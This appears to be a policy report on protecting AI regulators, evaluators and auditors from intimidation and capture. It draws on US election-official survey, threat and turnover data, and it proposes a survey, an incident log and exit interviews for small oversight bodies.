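# Keeping AI Oversight Staff in Place Under Political Intimidation

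## Who oversees AI, and why election officials are a useful comparison

AI oversight staff check AI systems or the companies that build them. Most work for governments and some for private firms, in small teams. They are useful only if they can report unwelcome findings and still have a job and a safe home. People who dislike the findings can make that difficult through threats, lawsuits, dismissals or well-paid job offers. Other public servants have faced the same problem. It is unusually well documented among staff in American election offices, who have worked under political attack since the 2020 presidential election.

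Oversight staff work as regulators, evaluators or auditors. Regulators are officials with legal power to set or enforce rules for AI companies. Evaluators are people or organizations that test what AI models can do and how safely they behave, usually without power to enforce anything. Auditors are outsiders who check and report whether a company meets a stated standard.

Regulators at the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, have had power since 2 August 2026 to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots and AI agents. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may evaluate a model when a company's documents do not settle whether the company complies, or when the Office wants to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole. It can request access to the model, including source code, and the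 Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. These requests are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover and by the power to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Few people exercise these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that two of the Office's units, one for compliance and one for the most advanced models, have 71 people together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

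Britain's evaluators work for the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the government's science and technology department. In one recent project, they measured the hacking ability of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that two performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. It tests models before release because the companies let it (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department.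 CAISSI was previously called CAISI and, before that, the AI Safety Institute.

Pure auditors are the hardest of the three to find. The closest example is Britain's "assurance" industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who name Apollo Research and Faculty AI as part of it, want the institute to help write requirements for the most sensitive uses of AI and the UK Accreditation Service to certify the firms that meet them. This is still a proposal, and until someone settles the standards, much of what such firms sell is probably closer to evaluation than to audit.

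### Intimidation, capture and the sources of pressure

Intimidation means threats, harassment or punishment meant to change how an official does the job or to make the official leave. Capture means that an oversight body serves those it should check, or a political faction, instead of its legal purpose. Intimidation targets individuals and often leaves evidence, such as a voicemail or a dismissal letter, while capture affects the whole office and can happen without threats or harassment, for instance if evaluators soften a report because they hope to see the next model early. Intimidation can also occur without capture, as when a clerk gets death threats but keeps certifying accurate counts.

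Vacancies connect the two. When a threatened expert leaves, whoever controls the appointment can pick a more compliant replacement. *Turning the Tide on Turnover*, a study by the American political reform group Issue One, describes two counties that each show part of this sequence.

In Cochise County, Arizona, Lisa Marra had directed elections for more than five years when the county's board of supervisors illegally asked her to release ballots from her custody for a full hand count. She resigned, calling her working environment "physically and emotionally threatening". Her successor left within six months and returned to his old county after election sceptics in Cochise had, in his words, "ridiculed" and "intimidated" him. Pressure drove these experts out, but Issue One's account gives no sign that their replacements were more pliable.

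Shasta County, California, shows the other part. In May 2025 its board of supervisors gave the top election job to Clint Curtis, who, Issue One reports, has embraced fringe theories from the election denier movement, whose followers reject the official result of the 2020 election. His two predecessors had left because of their health. One of them, Cathy Darling Allen, had served for nearly 20 years and had been diagnosed with heart failure. She wrote that she needed to reduce stress and that election work in the current climate made this hard, which is a weaker claim than saying that threats drove her out. Neither county shows the complete path from threat to compliant successor, so that path is an inference from the two cases together, though a fairly natural one.

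What followed in Shasta is better documented. *Election denying California clerk slow to count ballots* (Sabalow, 2026) reports that on election night in November 2026, Shasta was the only one of California's 58 counties with widespread counting delays. Reporters found overflowing ballot boxes, too few staff and ballots in the wrong bins. The first results came around 10 p.m., two hours after most other counties had posted theirs. Sabalow blames apparent incompetence and does not allege a rigged count. This is one county on one night, but it suggests that an office can lose its ability to do routine work before anyone has shown that its findings are biased.

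Oversight staff face pressure from four groups: members of the public, prosecutors and litigants, political superiors, and the companies under scrutiny. Each group has different means of applying pressure, so a protection against one may be useless against another. Bulletproof glass, for example, does not protect an evaluator from a minister who wants to remove her.

Members of the public can threaten, harass and occasionally attack officials; somebody firebombed an election office in a rural Colorado county. Prosecutors and litigants can put officials through months of worry and leave them with large legal bills, even if the case fails. Courts can also help officials. A jury awarded two Georgia election workers $148 million after finding that Rudy Giuliani, the former mayor of New York, had defamed them. Political superiors control posts, budgets and often publication. CAISSI is the current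 example in AI. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials say its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a reported plan to move three of them there.

The companies can influence oversight staff less openly. They decide whether evaluators without legal powers can see a model, they may pay the auditors, and they can hire the staff away. Election officials have plenty of experience with the first three groups but not much with companies, so evidence about company influence has to come mainly from other kinds of inspection.

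### What American election officials do

Roughly 10,000 local jurisdictions run elections in the United States, rather than a national office. In most states these are counties, but in Michigan, Wisconsin and most of New England they are the far more numerous cities, towns and townships. The chief local election official is in charge of elections in each jurisdiction. Voters elect some of these officials, while county commissions, bipartisan boards or other elected officials appoint the rest.

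Election officials' work is mainly logistics under tight legal rules. For *The HR of Democracy*, McLaughlin and Handy (2026) led a team that observed election offices in 30 jurisdictions across 17 states around the 2024 presidential election and interviewed officials in ten more. Months before a vote, staff review candidates' petitions, test voting equipment, clean up the voter rolls and prepare to train poll workers. Ballot design, early voting, Election Day and certification, the formal confirmation of the result, follow. A large county such as San Joaquin in California, with about 400,000 registered voters, has specialised teams for this, while in Buckeye Township, Michigan, with about 1,200, a single clerk is responsible, with helpers on Election Day. Many chief election officials also keep marriage or property records. They earn less than other heads of local government departments.

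Few people paid attention to this before 2020. After that year's presidential election, Donald Trump and his allies falsely claimed that fraud had decided it, and officials of both parties were accused of crimes. In a 2024 survey cited by Issue One, nearly 70 percent of responding election officials reported intimidation. By November 2025, half of the counties in 11 western states had changed their chief election official at least once.

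The evidence only partly supports reading the second figure as a result of the first. Researchers often track departures by four-year turnover, the share of offices whose chief changed between one election and the one four years later. This share was already rising two decades before 2020, though it has risen faster since. McLaughlin and Handy also heard about low pay, unpaid new duties, long hours and cramped offices, and they conclude that threats and harassment explain only some of the burnout and turnover. Any comparison with AI oversight staff has to account for these other causes too.

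### Where the comparison fits

Election officials and AI oversight staff both do technical work that outsiders can rarely check. Most voters could not judge an accuracy test on a ballot scanner, and most politicians could not judge a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack. They have to trust the staff and the procedure, so the staff are an obvious target for anyone who wants to discredit the result.

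Both also get little attention until someone contests a result, and then the attention is intense. An election official from Missouri told McLaughlin and Handy's team that a county treasurer who puts a check in the wrong account can just fix it, but if her own office makes a mistake, even one it corrects, "I'll still be on the national news that night." An AI evaluator who wrongly clears a dangerous model or holds up a safe one could expect similar attention.

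Election officials and AI oversight staff are most alike in who receives their findings. Officials who certify a count tell a powerful person that he has lost. Staff who report a bad safety evaluation can be telling a powerful company that its product is not ready, or a government that an industry it favours needs restraint. Kim Wyman, a Republican who used to run elections in Washington state, told Issue One that a losing campaign sometimes finds it easier to accuse the referees than to examine its own mistakes. A company whose model has failed a test can likewise accuse the evaluators instead of examining its own mistakes.

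### Where it fits badly

The first problem is that AI oversight has few people and almost no backup. Elections are run by some 10,000 jurisdictions, so one failure stays local. When Shasta's count stalled, no major issues came from California's other 57 counties. But if five people leave the EU's 36-person evaluation unit, it loses about one in seven of its staff, and no neighbouring unit with the same powers can lend replacements. Plans for handover and stand-in staff therefore matter more for an AI body than for a typical county. A small staff is cheaper to protect, though. Home security or legal cover for a few dozen evaluators is a minor budget item, unlike the same package for every election office in the country.

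Elected clerks also answer to voters. A county board generally cannot dismiss an elected clerk it dislikes, but voters can remove a bad one. Shasta's voters appeared to do that in June 2026. CalMatters' *Election denier likely loses job in Shasta County* (2026) had Joanna Francescut, a former worker in the elections office, ahead of Curtis with about 56 percent of the vote. The remedy was slow, because Curtis kept the post until the end of the year and ran the troubled November count. It was also erratic, because the same voters approved a measure requiring hand counts and voter ID that conflicts with state law. AI oversight staff are appointed to posts inside ministries, agencies and firms, so they need another source of the independence that elected clerks get from the ballot. The usual substitute is removal protection, a legal rule that an official can be dismissed only for stated causes,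 such as neglect of duty. For AI bodies, the experience of appointed election directors like Marra is a better guide than that of elected clerks.

Election officials and AI evaluators differ in how much they could earn elsewhere. An election director who resigns has few obvious employers who would double her salary, while an AI evaluator may well have several, including some of the companies whose models she tests. Britain's institute pays less than the private sector, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has recruited top technical people. Protection from threats might be enough to keep a county clerk, but an evaluator could still have strong financial reasons to leave. Evaluators' departures are also harder to interpret, since a frightened evaluator can take a better job and never mention the fear. Outside offers also create a risk of capture that hardly exists in elections,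 because an evaluator has a reason to go easy on a company she hopes to join.

Elections also differ from AI evaluations in their timing, a difference that gets less attention. The law fixes the date of an election, so everyone could see by 10 p.m. that Shasta's results were late. No comparable rule requires AI testing bodies to publish an evaluation on a certain day. If one stops publishing, months may pass before anyone asks why. An AI body would have to create its own deadlines, for example by fixing publication dates in advance.

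### Three grades of evidence

It is much easier to find out whether an office adopted a protection than whether it worked, so this report uses three labels to distinguish them. A protection is "tested" if researchers have compared people or offices that had it with a group that lacked it. It has "held" if it withstood a documented challenge. It is "adopted" if the evidence shows only that someone put it in place.

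Durham County, North Carolina, has installed bulletproof glass, ballistic doors, panic buttons and a separate mailroom exhaust system at its election office, in case a letter contains something toxic. These precautions are sensible, but on the available record they rate only as adopted, the lowest grade. Criminal laws against threatening election officials have held: people made threats, and courts convicted offenders from at least ten states. Those convictions show that the laws work when prosecutors use them, but not whether they reduce threats. Durham's equipment would count as tested if a study compared resignations in Durham and similarly equipped counties with resignations in counties that had bought no such equipment. A protection would still count as tested if the study found that it had failed.

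A study of that kind is feasible with thousands of election offices, but mostly not with a handful of AI bodies, each under a different government and different law. The best evidence from within AI oversight will usually be that a protection held. Tested protections will mostly have to come from elections and other inspectorates, allowing for differences in numbers, appointment and pay.

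## Measuring intimidation among staff

An oversight body cannot tell whether a protection works without knowing how much pressure its staff are under. It can survey them or log incidents as they happen. Researchers have surveyed American election officials about threats every year since 2022, long enough to show what such surveys can establish and how they can mislead.

### The Brennan Center surveys

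The most useful model is the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026). The center, a law and policy institute at New York University, emailed 8,760 officials and received 834 replies between 27 January and 26 February. It weighted the replies by region and jurisdiction size to match the national mix of offices, and reports a margin of error of plus or minus 3 percentage points.

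Pop-up messages defined harassment, abuse and threats separately. Harassment meant persistent, uninvited behaviour that causes distress or fear, such as stalking. Abuse meant demeaning or offensive comments, gestures or actions. A threat meant explicitly or implicitly expressing an intention to harm the official or someone associated with them, implying imminent risk. The distinction is useful in practice because police can act on a threat but can do little about a demeaning voicemail.

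In 2026, 32 percent of election officials said they had experienced at least one of the three because of their job. According to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026), 14 percent had received threats, and 65 percent of those had received one in person, most commonly at the office. The 65 percent figure is based on fewer than 120 people, so its margin of error is nearly 9 points.

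The comparable share for all three kinds together was 36 percent in the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2024) and 38 percent in its *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025). Some accounts wrongly give 38 percent for 2026. That figure is probably either the 2025 result or the one the Brennan Center first published for 2024, before it corrected an error in its weights.

### Did intimidation fall after 2025?

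Chance alone probably does not explain the drop from 38 to 32 percent. The margin of error for the difference between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For two margins of 3 points, that is √(9 + 9), or about 4.2 points, which is less than the 6-point drop. The published margins are rounded, but a calculation from the number of replies gives about 4.5 points, which is still less than the drop. The drop since 2024 is only 4 points, which is within the margin. The share of officials who had received threats was 14 percent in both 2024 and 2026.

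Nonresponse bias is a bigger worry than sampling error. Only about 9.5 percent of the invited officials replied in 2026, and nobody knows how they differ from the rest. Officials who have been mistreated may be keener to describe it, or they may be warier of links in unexpected emails. If they were one and a half times as likely to reply as their colleagues, a true share of 24 percent would produce the reported 32 percent. If they were only two-thirds as likely to reply, the true share would be about 41 percent. Weighting by region and size does not remove this bias, because officials who have been threatened can reply at a different rate from those who have not, even in neighboring counties of the same size.

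A bias of this kind, if steady, would distort every year's level but have little effect on the change between years. The response rate fell only slightly, from about 10.1 percent in 2025 to 9.5 percent in 2026. This is mildly reassuring, but different sorts of people may still have replied each year.

The question's wording is a bigger problem for the trend. In 2024 the Brennan Center asked whether officials had "ever" experienced harassment, abuse or threats because of their job, and it seems to have kept that wording. An official's true answer can therefore never change from yes to no. The national share answering yes can fall only if different people hold the jobs, different people reply, or people change how they remember and describe what happened.

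Survivor bias, the error of studying only those who remain after a process has removed others, is hard to avoid when measuring intimidation among staff. In Gillespie County, Texas, poll watchers filmed election staff in a dark parking lot and tried to force their way into a secure ballot vault, and some staff endured stalking and threats. The Brennan Center reports that the entire staff resigned in August 2022, and that at least one of them cited threats in her resignation letter. A survey of serving officials the following year could have reached only their replacements, and the county might have looked calmer because intimidation had driven the previous staff out.

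The effect does not need to be large to matter. If 38 of 100 officials have experienced mistreatment, and six of them resign and are replaced by six people with no such experience, the share falls to 32 percent even though nobody has become less hostile. In practice the drop would usually be smaller, because some of those who stay will have their first bad experience during the year, and many replacements have already worked in elections. Gronke, Manson and Shafer (2025), in *Today’s Election Administration Landscape*, put the typical chief official's experience at seven years in the current post and 11 in election work overall.

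The share of officials who had ever experienced mistreatment may also have fallen because newcomers who took over after the 2024 election, which Gronke and colleagues describe as relatively uneventful, had an easier start. The Brennan figures do not separate this effect from the loss of mistreated officials, so the fall is weak evidence that the job has become safer. Asking officials about the past 12 months and interviewing people who left would help.

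### Why another survey found far more

The Elections & Voting Information Center (EVIC, 2025), a research centre at Reed College, surveyed chief local election officials between August and October 2024 and reported much higher figures. It received 659 replies, a response rate of 21.2 percent.

| Percent of officials, 2024 | Brennan Center, ever | EVIC, ever | EVIC, within the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
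| Insulted | no separate question | 70 | 51 |
| Harassed | 34 (harassed or abused) | 56 | 36 |
| Threatened | 14 | 29 | 15 |

In EVIC's questionnaire, 70 percent of officials reported being "Insulted verbally, in writing, or online". This appears to be the figure that Issue One describes as the share of officials reporting intimidation. That description is wrong, because the questionnaire's list of incidents had no item called intimidation, and an insult need not be an attempt to influence anyone's work.

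Differences in the questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. The Brennan Center asked two broad yes-or-no questions and supplied definitions. EVIC listed six kinds of incident, including property damage and malicious impersonation, and asked when each had last happened, without defining them. One angry email could count as harassment on the EVIC form, while the Brennan definition requires persistence. However, the definitions cannot explain the whole gap. The Brennan Center counted demeaning comments as abuse, which ought to cover most insults, yet its combined figure for harassment and abuse is half of EVIC's figure for insults. Many people probably do not think of a rude message as "abuse" until they are asked about it specifically.

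EVIC and the Brennan Center also surveyed different people at different times, but answers to one question suggest that this matters less. Both asked, in the same words, whether the official personally knew anyone who had left election work at least partly because of fear, threats or intimidation. The Brennan Center found 33 percent in 2024. EVIC found 48 percent, but that figure leaves out about 150 respondents with no recorded answer. As a share of everyone who took the survey, it is about 37 percent, fairly close to the Brennan result. The two groups of officials do not seem different enough for one to have received twice as many threats.

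An AI oversight body should therefore settle the wording of its questions before the first survey and keep it the same, and it should not compare its percentages with those from a different questionnaire. EVIC's time categories are also worth copying because they yield a figure for the past year, which can fall when conditions improve, as well as one for whole careers.

Averages can hide the places where pressure is worst. Gronke and colleagues found that seven in ten officials in the largest jurisdictions had experienced harassment. In the Brennan Center's first analysis of the 2024 data, before the weights were corrected, 36 percent of all officials had experienced harassment or abuse, compared with just over half of those in counties where most residents were Hispanic or people of color. An AI agency's average could hide the same problem if most of the hostility went to two people named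 on a contested evaluation.

EVIC also asked what officials did in response. According to Gronke and colleagues, 30 percent had reduced their contact with the public, 42 percent had changed policies or procedures, and 14 percent had considered leaving. Officials with no incidents skipped the first two questions, so those two percentages probably describe only officials who had experienced an incident. They are also hard to interpret, because a change of procedure could be a new lock on the office door or a decision to stop explaining results in public. An oversight body's questionnaire should separate such different outcomes.

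### What hostile messages contain

Surveys count people who remember an incident but reveal little about what was said to them. Researchers at the University of Arkansas collected 580 hostile messages that election administrators received after the 2020 election. The project's first account drew on interviews with 15 administrators in six Mid-Atlantic states, and later work raised the number to 26.

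An undergraduate researcher on the project checked whether the sender of each message expressed an intent to threaten, whether the message specified a violent act or an identifiable target, and whether a reasonable person in the recipient's position would fear imminent harm. Only about 5 percent of the messages met all three conditions. Another 38 percent were classified as "violent talk" and nearly 57 percent as "cyberbullying". These percentages describe messages already identified as hostile and depend on one classification scheme, so they don't show how often officials receive threats. They suggest, however, that a log restricted to prosecutable threats would omit nearly all the hostile messages that staff receive. The administrators reported fear, stress and disruption at work even from messages that did not meet the legal standard.

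Law enforcement records have a similar gap. Reuters' *‘Kill them’*, published before the 2022 midterm elections, describes an Arizona county whose officials referred at least 100 messages and posts to the FBI and state counter-terrorism officials. Reuters found no evidence that the authorities considered any of them a prosecutable threat. In the Brennan Center's 2024 survey, 45 percent of threatened officials had not reported the threats to law enforcement, and in 2025 nearly two in five had not.

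An office's own records can fill part of this gap, and they show timing better than an annual survey does. The Bridging Divides Initiative's *Analysis of Threat and Harassment Data for the 2024 Election* (2024) tracks hostile incidents against officials, poll workers and volunteers in the run-up to the vote and immediately after it. An AI oversight body could use the same method to see whether hostility rises before it publishes an evaluation, when pressure might still change the text, or only afterwards.

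### The missing survey of AI oversight staff

Nobody appears to have published a survey of intimidation among AI regulators, evaluators or auditors. The nearest studies cover other people or other subjects. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to AI. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) comes closer because it includes interviews with evaluators about what they want to test and what prevents them, but those obstacles may be ordinary ones, such as a lack of money.

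Two other surveys concern employees of AI companies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 percent of AI workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent cited the loss of equity or vesting. These figures deserve caution because they come from a commercial agency. The second survey, by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, is open to staff at six leading AI developers and asks about barriers to speaking up. A university ethics board has approved the survey, and AIWI plans to publish a report.

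For oversight staff themselves, there are arguments about incentives but no data on how often intimidation occurs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that legal risk, real or perceived, can give evaluators a reason to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. These claims are plausible, but none of them shows how often evaluators have changed a finding. A shared survey across several oversight bodies could begin to measure this.

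### A questionnaire for a small office

A national survey of election officials can get replies from only one in ten and still have hundreds of responses. An AI oversight body with 36 evaluators has to survey all of them. There is no sampling error if everyone replies, but each missing reply adds uncertainty. If 24 reply and six of them report a threat, the number threatened could be anywhere from six to 18, because the 12 who didn't reply may also have been threatened. The body should publish that range alongside the count and avoid percentages, which make small changes look dramatic.

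Anonymity is the harder problem, since a job title and a date may identify someone in a team this small. An outside organization, such as a university, should run the survey, hold the individual answers and release only totals, with no breakdown that isolates fewer than five people. It should store no names, because a court or a records request might force it to disclose them. It could also borrow from AIWI's survey, which runs without cookies or IP tracking, leaves every question optional and advises respondents to use a personal device on a private network.

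The following questionnaire covers the past 12 months and would take about ten minutes. It adapts the EVIC grid to the people who can pressure AI oversight staff.

1. Because of your oversight work, has anyone done any of the following to you? For each, answer never, once or more than once, and say whether the latest occasion was in the past three months.
   - Insulted or belittled you.
   - Contacted, followed or watched you repeatedly when you did not want it.
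   - Said or implied that they would harm you, your family or a colleague.
   - Published your home address or other private details.
   - Threatened you personally with a lawsuit, complaint or investigation.
   - Threatened your job, promotion, budget or security clearance.
   - Suggested that a finding could affect your access to a model, a contract or a future job.
2. Who did it: a member of the public, a prosecutor or litigant, a political or administrative superior, a company you check, or someone else?
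3. Did you report it? If so, to whom, and what happened? If not, why not?
4. Did anyone press you to change, narrow, delay or withhold a finding for reasons other than the evidence, legal confidentiality or security?
5. Did you soften, narrow, delay or withhold a finding because you feared the consequences for yourself, your team or your access to a model?
6. Do you know of a colleague's finding to which this happened?
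7. Have you considered leaving because of anything you reported above?

The fourth and fifth questions have a precedent in EVIC, which asked election officials whether officials in their jurisdiction had pressed them to bend the rules or favour one side, and then whether they had changed any policies because of political pressure. The two questions need separate answers because one evaluator can resist explicit pressure, while another can soften a report without being asked.

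Few evaluators will be comfortable answering yes to the fifth question. Survey researchers sometimes protect people with a coin toss. Those who get heads answer yes regardless, and the rest answer truthfully, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is an admission. With only 36 people, the coin would add an error of about 33 percentage points either way, which makes the result useless. The sixth question is a better fallback, but its answers can't be used to count cases because several people may have the same one in mind. A reviewer from outside the team can also compare drafts with published reports and ask for the reason behind each substantial change.

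### The incident log

Each log entry should have a category and include the date, the channel, a copy of the message or a note of the exact words, and the evaluation or decision concerned. It should also record who received the report, what they did, and whether the work changed afterwards.

| Category | What belongs in it | Count as intimidation? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Stated or clearly implied harm to a person | Yes |
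| Menacing talk | Violent language that stops short of a threat | Yes |
| Harassment or insults | Unwanted contact, demeaning messages, publication of private details | If repeated or tied to a demand |
| Pressure through position | Warnings about jobs, budgets, lawsuits or access to models | If meant to change a finding or force someone out |
| Criticism | Hostile articles, speeches and complaints about the body's work | No |

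The last category protects the log's credibility. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, as part of "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and objects to its chief executive's political views. METR's staff may find this unpleasant, but it is political criticism. A body that counted it as intimidation would inflate its figures, and its critics could fairly complain. The date is still worth recording in case a wave of threats follows.

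Staff will not log every threat. If the annual survey turns up ten threats and the log has four, the reporting system is missing more than half of them. The body should check the answers to the third question before concluding that there were few threats that year.

### Exit interviews

The log and the survey miss people who have already left, so an outsider should interview everyone who leaves. The interviewer should not be a former manager, since the leaver may need a reference from that manager or may be leaving because of them. The interviewer should ask the same seven questions, then repeat them about six months later, when the leaver has settled into a new job and has less to lose. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* provides opening wording that tells interviewees they may decline any question and that quotations will carry no identifying details.

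An open call for bad experiences is easier to organize than interviews with everyone who leaves, but it cannot replace them. *Discrimination in AI safety* (Lorenz, 2026), for instance, invites people who work in AI safety to report workplace harassment and discrimination in confidential calls. An open call can uncover serious cases, but it cannot show how common they are, because people with nothing to report have no reason to get in touch. Interviews with every leaver also include those who had no bad experiences. If perhaps five people leave each year, the outside interviewer may have to pool two or three years of answers before publishing anything, and should agree with each leaver beforehand which matters are too urgent to wait.

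## Finding out why people leave

An oversight body needs turnover rates to tell whether it is losing more people than usual, and whether people in calmer offices are leaving just as fast. Exit interviews cannot show this, because each one records only one person's reasons for leaving. American election offices have an unusually long series of turnover rates.

### How quickly election officials leave

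*Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000–2024* (Ferrer, Thompson and Orey, 2024), written for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington policy group, uses the names of 18,644 chief local election officials in 6,290 jurisdictions to measure turnover. It puts four-year turnover at about 28 percent in 2004, 34 percent in 2020 and 39 percent in 2022. An August 2025 update put the 2024 rate at 40.9 percent, according to States Newsroom's *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds* (2025).

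In jurisdictions with fewer than 100,000 voting-age residents, turnover climbed gradually from 27 percent in 2004 to 40 percent in 2024. In larger ones, it jumped from 31 percent in 2018 to nearly 46 percent in 2024, but 2018 was a low point. Turnover in large jurisdictions had averaged around 35 percent between 2004 and 2020, so the jump is closer to 11 points than 15, and most or all of it had happened by 2022.

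Four-year rates are awkward for an office that wants to compare one year with the next. Dividing them by four gives too low an answer, because an office that changes its chief twice in four years counts only once. It is better to start from the offices that kept their chief. If a share *r* of chiefs leaves every year, the share still in place after four years is (1 − *r*)⁴. With four-year turnover *T*, the yearly rate is therefore:

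*r* = 1 − (1 − *T*)^(1/4)

- For 2004: 1 − 0.72^(1/4) = 1 − 0.921 = 0.079, or 7.9 percent a year.
- For 2024: 1 − 0.591^(1/4) = 1 − 0.877 = 0.123, or 12.3 percent a year.

The formula treats every office and every year alike, but some offices lose their chiefs far more often than others, so the true average is somewhat higher than these figures.

An AI body with 36 evaluators would lose about three people a year at the 2004 rate and four or five at the 2024 rate. The body could not identify its rate from one year's count, because even at the lower rate, about one year in seven would have five or more departures by chance.

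### The case that intimidation drives people out

The timing fits. Between 2004 and 2020, four-year turnover rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points every four years. If that trend had continued, turnover would have been about 35 percent in 2022, but Ferrer and colleagues found it was about 39 percent. This was the largest break from trend in the six election cycles they checked.

The geographic pattern fits too. Issue One counted changes of chief election official in 11 western states from November 2020 to November 2025. At least one chief had left in 80 percent of counties where the 2020 presidential margin was five points or less, compared with 40 percent of counties where it was above 50 points. Converted in the same way, but over five years, these figures come to about 28 and 10 percent a year. The second is close to the national rate of 9.9 percent for 2016 to 2020, so officials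 in places where nobody had much reason to dispute the result were leaving about as fast as officials nationwide had before the threats began.

About 76 percent of the western departures were voluntary, while 13 percent came from term limits and 5 percent from lost elections. Issue One's state figures add up to 152 officials who left fixed-term posts for personal reasons, and 93 of them, or 61 percent, left before their terms ended. Planned retirements would more often come at the end of a term, but it is hard to say how unusual 61 percent is without a figure from before 2020.

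NOTUS's *Harassment Is Driving Local Election Officials in Swing States* found that clerk turnover in Michigan, Arizona and Nevada was twice as high between 2020 and 2024 as between 2016 and 2020. Some officials gave hostility as their reason for leaving. Nichol Scribner, a clerk in rural Montana, resigned in 2023 after what she called an extremely stressful year of ongoing health problems and "multiple threats".

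### Reasons for caution

Turnover among election officials was rising long before 2020, and in 2016 it was 2.6 points above trend, which nobody attributes to a wave of threats. Some states also routinely have high turnover. The Texas Tribune's *About 40% of Texas election administrators leave their job* (2024) describes a loss of that size in every presidential cycle, so comparing the state's latest figure with the national average for 2004 would make its usual turnover look like a crisis.

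Issue One's comparison of contested and lopsided counties also has problems. Contested counties are often large, and large counties lose more officials anyway. In the West, 60 percent of counties with more than 500,000 people had lost a chief, compared with 45 percent of those with 10,000 or fewer. That 15-point difference is much smaller than the 40 points between contested and lopsided counties, so size alone probably doesn't explain the result. Arizona also distorts the comparison, because it was closely contested and usually has two chief officials per county, while other western states have one. If each official had a 50 percent chance of leaving, 75 percent of counties with two would lose at least one.

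Issue One also found that 53 western chiefs left in the year after the 2024 election, nearly as many as the 55 who left in the year after the 2020 election. Votebeat (2026) presents this as a sign that turnover has not eased. But 14 of the 53 were New Mexico clerks whom term limits had barred from running again, so intimidation isn't needed to explain why they left.

The national data allow a fairer comparison, since they cover the same kinds of places before and after 2020. Ferrer and colleagues found that turnover rose from 33 percent in 2018 to 40 percent in 2022 in battleground states, and from 32 to 37 percent in the remaining states. The rise was only two points larger in battleground states, which could be due to chance or to their larger jurisdictions. Officials in safe states also received threats, so this difference does not measure the whole effect of intimidation. When the researchers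 matched jurisdictions by population, they still found a steeper recent rise in places Joe Biden had won than in places Donald Trump had won, which supports a political explanation.

The most direct test of whether harassment drives officials out found no effect. Ferrer and colleagues linked their turnover records to a 2023 survey in which officials said whether they had experienced harassment or threats, or knew of someone who had retired because of them. Turnover was similar in places with more and less harassment. The researchers don't treat this result as conclusive, with good reason, because survivor bias could hide an effect. If a county lost its clerk to threats and her replacement had a quieter time, the county would look calm in the survey.

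"Voluntary" is also a poor guide to why people leave, because it covers everyone from a frightened official to one with a better job. It would be a mistake to explain the following two voluntary departures the same way. Dena Dawson left Lane County, Oregon, after two years as clerk because she had won a promotion to run elections for the whole state. Joe Gloria, who ran elections in the Nevada county that includes Las Vegas, left for a job with an association of election professionals, but he and his son had received threats before he left, and at the worst point police came to his house every hour.

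Age accounts for some of the rest. The Bipartisan Policy Center found that 62 percent of officials aged 65 or over in 2020 had since left, compared with 36 percent of those between 50 and 65. The share of officials aged 50 or over also rose, from about 63 percent in surveys from 2004 to 2008 to 74 percent by 2020. This aging would have raised turnover even without hostility, though officials who have reached retirement age can also leave more easily when threats start.

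### Is workload the real cause?

Election officials often complain of too much work, and workload could explain a rise in turnover that started well before 2020. Ferrer tested one version of this idea in *The Effect of Workload on Public Official Retention*. He used voter records from 2014 to 2020 to count each jurisdiction's election days, which averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 a year. He then used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes in each jurisdiction with changes in others in its state over the same period. If workload drives people out, turnover should rise where the number of elections rises.

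Ferrer found no statistically significant relationship between the number of elections and turnover in any version of the test. In his main estimates, each additional election over two years went with turnover between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points lower. Even the least precise of these estimates makes it unlikely that an extra election raises two-year turnover by as much as one point.

This is good evidence against a narrow claim, but an official can run the same number of elections as before and still have far more work because of records requests, new security rules or early voting. In Kiowa County Press' *Election workers face stress, low pay as midterms near*, McLaughlin attributes burnout, as in other fields, to rising demands without the resources to meet them. A count of election days would miss most of those demands. The data also end in 2020, before the wave of threats. Ferrer suggests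 that pay, the political environment and partisan pressure may matter more, but his study did not test them, so it does not establish that intimidation is the cause.

Surveys that ask officials about their hours point to both workload and harassment as causes. EVIC's *Declining Job Satisfaction Among Local Election Administrators* found that each was associated with lower job satisfaction. Harassment was more strongly associated with whether officials were "very satisfied". Officials who had the largest increase in workload but no harassment were more likely to be "very satisfied" than harassed officials with no increase in workload. Yet the largest lasting fall in satisfaction was in jurisdictions with 5,000 voters or fewer, where harassment is less common, and EVIC's researchers say they cannot fully explain this.

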